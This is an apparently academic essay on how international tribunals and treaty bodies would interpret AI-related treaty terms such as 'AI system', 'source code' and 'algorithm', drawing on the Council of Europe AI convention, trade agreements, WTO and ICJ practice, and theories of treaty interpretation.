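The convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The drafters took this from the OECD's 2023 definition. They said in the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) that they wanted to harmonise terminology and wanted the definition to "stay valid despite future technological developments". A party would therefore struggle to argue that "AI system" covers only the techniques of 2024, and a tribunal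 would not need the presumption from *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* to reject that argument.

The drafters also accepted that governments might specify the definition further in national law, "without limiting its scope", so a government may add technical detail but may not exclude systems that the convention covers. The EU's AI Act uses a very similar definition, but guidelines that the European Commission issued in February 2025 leave out some simple systems, such as those that forecast a price from its past average. If a tribunal thought that such a program "infers" its output, the EU could not rely on the guidelines to exclude it. The Commission would have a reasonable answer, because the drafters contrasted AI with simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people, and an averaging formula is such a rule.

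Both explanations appear only in the explanatory report, which carries a warning that it is not an authoritative interpretation. A tribunal would probably treat the report as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, like the classification documents in *US–Gambling*. The warning matters little for the point about national definitions, since a party cannot use its own law to excuse a breach anyway.

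The convention also inherited the OECD definition's ambiguity about where a model ends and a system begins. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's work. They concluded that the OECD's revisions had worsened the definition's ambiguities, this one in particular. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface.

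This boundary can decide who is responsible. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the AlienChat app over obscene chatbot output and did not blame the underlying model. Under the convention, a company that publishes only a model's weights could argue that it has not built a "system". This argument would probably fail because the convention covers activities throughout a system's lifecycle, and the drafters gave model building and fine-tuning as examples of these activities.

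### Exemptions with no judge

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a public agency or a private company carries them out. The convention excludes matters of national defence altogether, using wording from the Council of Europe's statute. The drafters tried to keep the security exemption narrow by explaining that it applies only so far as an activity relates to national security. If a government uses one system for both intelligence work and welfare payments, the convention still covers the payments. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

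A further exemption covers research and development until someone makes the system "available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. AI companies often let their own staff use a model for months before releasing it, and the explanatory report does not resolve whether such a model is already "available for use". A company could argue that it is not. Its opponent could answer that employees are users too, and that the drafters wanted to cover the whole lifecycle.

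No court has the power to resolve it either. Parties must settle disputes through negotiation or another peaceful means they agree on, which can include taking the dispute to the conference of the parties. The conference may also recommend interpretations of legal terms. The Council of Europe says these recommendations are not legally binding, but expects the parties to consider them in good faith. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, a recommendation could still count as a subsequent agreement if it expressed real agreement between the parties. The conference would have good reason to clarify the text this way, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

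The conference cannot meet yet, because the convention is not in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states.

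Even in force, the convention would provide little evidence of how the rest of the world understands its terms. Schwab and colleagues point out that the eleven non-member states in the negotiations included none from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. China took no part, so nobody could use the negotiating record to show what China meant by a word.

Two European courts might interpret the definition anyway. Once the convention is in force for the EU, it will become part of EU law, and the EU's Court of Justice will be able to rule on its meaning for the EU and its member states. The European Court of Human Rights has no power to enforce the AI convention, but it often consults other treaties when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither court's reading would bind the United States or Japan.

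### Why a trade tribunal could rule first

A government that joins the AI convention is still bound by its trade agreements. Parties may go on applying earlier treaties, including trade agreements, as long as they respect the convention's object and purpose. Many trade agreements let one government bring a case against another before a panel without getting the other's consent again.

A dispute would most likely arise over the protection of source code, the instructions that programmers write. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in effect since 2020, bars a government from demanding access to a foreign company's source code, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for selling the software. In the agreement, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. Regulators and courts may still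 demand access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding.

Suppose Canada required every developer to give a public institute its model's weights and training code before release, and the United States complained. A panel would probably find that the weights are not source code. Specialists distinguish the code that people write from the numbers that training produces, and a panel could consult their usage under Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention, as the International Court of Justice did for "main channel". The clause also protects algorithms, but only those that source code expresses. The United States could argue that a trained model is an algorithm because it calculates an output from an input, but developers store the weights separately from the code.

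The training code clearly falls under the clause, so Canada would have to rely on the exception. Canada could argue that testing one model before its release is a specific examination. The United States could reply that a standing duty on every developer is not specific. Both readings fit the text, so the outcome would be hard to predict. The prediction about weights would change if the three governments had agreed that "source code" includes trained models, or if the negotiating record showed that they had meant to protect every trade secret in software.

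The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower clause that covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software used for "critical infrastructure", but it defines neither term. If hospitals and power companies use the same model that millions of people use to write emails, the developer could argue that the model is mass-market software, and the government could argue that it is used for critical infrastructure.

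Older commitments on services raise a different problem, because it can be unclear which listed service an AI product belongs to. In the 1990s, governments listed the services they would open to foreign companies under the WTO's services agreement, and many relied on a UN classification published in 1991. A government might have opened data processing without restriction but kept limits on medical or legal services. If a foreign chatbot gives medical advice, the exporting country will want to classify it as data processing and the importing country as medicine. *China–Publications* supports applying old words to a new way of delivering a service, but online music was already on sale when China made its commitment, whereas nothing like a modern chatbot was on sale in 1994.

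The importing government could also invoke national security. WTO rules allow measures that a member considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. In 2022 other panels found that the United States had not shown one when defending its tariffs on steel and aluminium. By that standard, a general fear of falling behind in AI would probably not be enough, though a serious breakdown in relations between two governments might be.

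### Appeals to a court without judges

The United States appealed the steel rulings in January 2023 to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. The WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so any government that loses can stop a ruling from taking legal effect by appealing.

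The EU, China, Canada and other WTO members set up an interim arrangement in 2020 under which arbitrators decide appeals between participants. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, but the United States has not. A dispute between the EU and China over a foreign AI service could therefore end in a binding award. In a dispute between the United States and China over the same words, the loser could appeal and leave the case unresolved.

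An unadopted WTO panel report may still influence later interpretations. The Appellate Body accepted in 1996 that such reports have no legal status but that a later panel may find useful guidance in their reasoning. If a panel carefully explained why a chatbot is or is not a data processing service, lawyers would cite its reasoning whether or not the WTO adopted the report. Under USMCA, governments cannot appeal a panel's decision, so the first ruling on "algorithm" could stand for years, even if trade lawyers found it unconvincing.

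### Consent and the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both governments have consented. They may consent after the dispute arises, as Botswana and Namibia did over the island they both claimed. They may also agree in advance to a treaty clause or protocol that gives the Court jurisdiction, as Germany and the United States had before *LaGrand*. Or each may have made a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, which is how Australia could sue Japan over whaling.

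Governments sometimes withdraw their consent to the Court's jurisdiction after losing a case. The United States lost *Avena* in 2004 and withdrew the next year from the protocol that had given the Court jurisdiction over both that case and *LaGrand*. In 2015, a year after losing the whaling case, Japan changed its general declaration to exclude disputes over the living resources of the sea. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has a general declaration in force. An AI dispute between the United States and China would therefore reach the Court only if both accepted a special clause giving it jurisdiction, and both usually avoid such clauses.

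The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without either government's consent, as it did on climate change. The opinion would not be binding, but governments that disagreed with the Court's reading of a term in an AI treaty would find their position harder to defend.

Arms control treaties seldom give a court compulsory jurisdiction. The ABM and INF treaties each had a joint commission that could act only if both sides agreed. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice by mutual consent. The convention's conference may also request an advisory opinion with the UN General Assembly's authorisation, but in 2021 it voted on the meaning of "law enforcement" without requesting one. Under the 2025 model agreement on superintelligence, there might be no neutral body to choose between an American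 and a Chinese reading of a word.

### Do the rules decide anything?

Even if a tribunal has jurisdiction, its decision is predictable only when the rules of interpretation limit what it can decide, and some scholars doubt that they do. Bianchi and Zarbiyev (2024), in *The Province of the Rules of Treaty Interpretation*, describe the methods in the Vienna Convention as "means to rationally justify certain interpretive outcomes". They quote the Belgian jurist Joe Verhoeven, who called the rules "very banal" because nobody would propose to read a treaty in bad faith or out of context. The permitted materials are also so varied that an interpreter can nearly always find one that supports the preferred result. An interpreter who finds the ordinary meaning unhelpful can turn to the treaty's object and purpose, and if that fails too, may be able to use later practice or another rule of international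 law.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave a more basic reason for doubt. In his example, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008. The pupil may have understood the instruction as "add two up to 1,000, then four up to 2,000". Repeating the rule will not prove the pupil wrong, because any series of numbers can fit some interpretation of it. By the same reasoning, Article 31 cannot determine how it should be applied.

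In *Golder* (1975), a British prisoner wanted to consult a solicitor about suing a prison officer for libel, and the Home Secretary refused permission. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial but does not expressly mention a right to bring a case. The European Court of Human Rights relied on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention and held by nine votes to three that the guarantee included such a right. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice disagreed because he thought governments would not have accepted such a duty without stating it. He attributed the dispute to differences in attitude so large that the two sides' arguments ran on "parallel tracks that never meet". An AI treaty could divide judges in the same way. A judge who saw it mainly as protection against catastrophe would probably read "frontier model" more broadly than one who saw it as a bargain between competing states.

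Bianchi and Zarbiyev still see interpretation as "a constrained activity". Wittgenstein's pupil is wrong because everyone who does arithmetic shares a practice of continuing the series with 1,002, and international lawyers likewise share conventions about which arguments are acceptable. These conventions rule out far-fetched readings, such as one that applied a ban on superintelligence to spam filters. They help much less when two readings are both defensible, as with "specific examination" in the trade clause.

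The WTO's anti-dumping agreement expressly allows for a provision to have more than one permissible interpretation, and a panel must then accept a national authority's measure that rests on any of them. The Appellate Body applied the Vienna rules to that agreement for more than twenty years without accepting a measure on this ground. In 2022, arbitrators hearing an appeal about frozen fries under the interim arrangement were more willing to leave room for a national authority's reading. Tribunals applying the same rules can therefore disagree about whether those rules lead to a single answer.

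When the rules allow more than one reading of a term, the result can depend on who interprets it. Bianchi and Zarbiyev argue that a reading often prevails because other lawyers defer to the institution behind it. In *Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice said that it should give "great weight" to the UN Human Rights Committee's reading of the treaty it supervises. But in 2021 the Court read "national origin" in the convention on racial discrimination more narrowly than that treaty's committee had. Judges would probably take seriously the readings of an expert body under an AI treaty, but they might not always follow them.

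### What the evidence on interpreters shows

*The Interpretative Practice of the International Court of Justice* (Lekkas, Merkouris and Peat, 2023) surveys the Court's first 75 years. Articles 31 to 33 appear in more than 30 of its decisions and advisory opinions, and in more than 65 opinions by individual judges. The Court usually begins with ordinary meaning and then turns to context and purpose, but it rarely explains how it found the ordinary meaning. In most cases it repeats the treaty's words and then states what they mean.

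The survey also found that the Court uses preparatory work flexibly. In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the two governments disagreed over whether a memorandum committed them to a particular way of settling their maritime boundary. A Norwegian ambassador had drafted the memorandum, and there was no record of the two governments' own discussions. The Court noted that neither the ambassador nor Norway had mentioned such a commitment when describing the memorandum, and reasoned that something so important would probably have come up.

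Two of the Court's rulings are hard to reconcile. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), it read the general law on the use of force into an exception for "essential security interests" in a treaty between Iran and the United States. In 2018 it interpreted a convention on organised crime that refers to the "sovereign equality" of states. Equatorial Guinea argued that this phrase included the immunity of senior officials, which derives from sovereign equality, but the Court refused to read the law of immunity into the convention. Lekkas and colleagues think the Court probably wanted to stop governments from using interpretation to get around the limits of its jurisdiction. A lawyer who relied only on the text of Article 31 would have struggled to predict both results.

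In 2017 Yahli Shereshevsky and Tom Noah published an experiment on the restriction on preparatory work. They gave treaty problems to more than 200 law students and about 90 experts in international law, and showed only some of them the preparatory work. Seeing it influenced the students' interpretations but had no significant effect on the experts'. This is some of the best evidence that training in the rules changes how people interpret treaties.

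This evidence is still limited. With so few experts, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The experts also knew what their profession expected of them, and no government was pressing them for a particular answer. A judge in a real case reads the record over many months while lawyers for both sides argue about it. Resistance to preparatory work also does not mean that experts agree on what a text means. Two of them could follow the restriction and still reach opposite conclusions about "control".

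Tribunals apply the same rules of interpretation differently. They vary in whether they emphasise text, intention or purpose, whether they prefer original or current meanings, and how readily they fill gaps, follow earlier rulings and use outside law. In 2013, Joost Pauwelyn and Manfred Elsig attributed these differences to how much discretion a treaty and its member governments leave a tribunal, and to what the tribunal gains or risks by using it. A permanent court with a steady flow of cases has more reason to build consistent case law than arbitrators appointed for one dispute.

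This makes the forum one of the most useful facts for predicting the result. The European Court of Human Rights, which has long treated its convention as a "living instrument", would probably read "AI system" broadly if a person had suffered harm. A trade panel would be more likely to start from dictionaries and the structure of a government's commitments, as the Appellate Body did with "sound recording distribution services". Predictions would be less certain for newly appointed arbitrators with no earlier rulings to study.

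### What litigated cases leave out

Most of the precedents for reading technical words come from disputes that governments chose to litigate, and these are not a representative sample. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the two sides in an ordinary lawsuit usually settle when both can foresee the result, so the cases that go to trial tend to be close. If governments agreed on how "AI system" applied to 95 products out of 100 and went to court over the other five, the judgments would make the term look far more uncertain than it was.

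The need for consent also skews the sample towards subjects such as boundaries and tariffs, because governments have let tribunals decide few disputes about their most important weapons. The cases therefore show how judges reason when states are willing to risk losing. They may be a good guide to how a panel would read "source code", but they are a poorer guide to how a nuclear power would read "autonomous" if nobody could overrule it.

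The unlitigated disputes over the ABM and INF treaties are more informative for that situation. In both, the United States defended the reading that allowed the technology it wanted, which was lasers in space under the ABM Treaty and armed drones under the INF Treaty. The text still had some influence, since Congress used the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty to restrict tests. But where major military powers disagree and have not agreed to let a judge decide, what each wants to build will probably predict its reading better than Articles 31 to 33 will.
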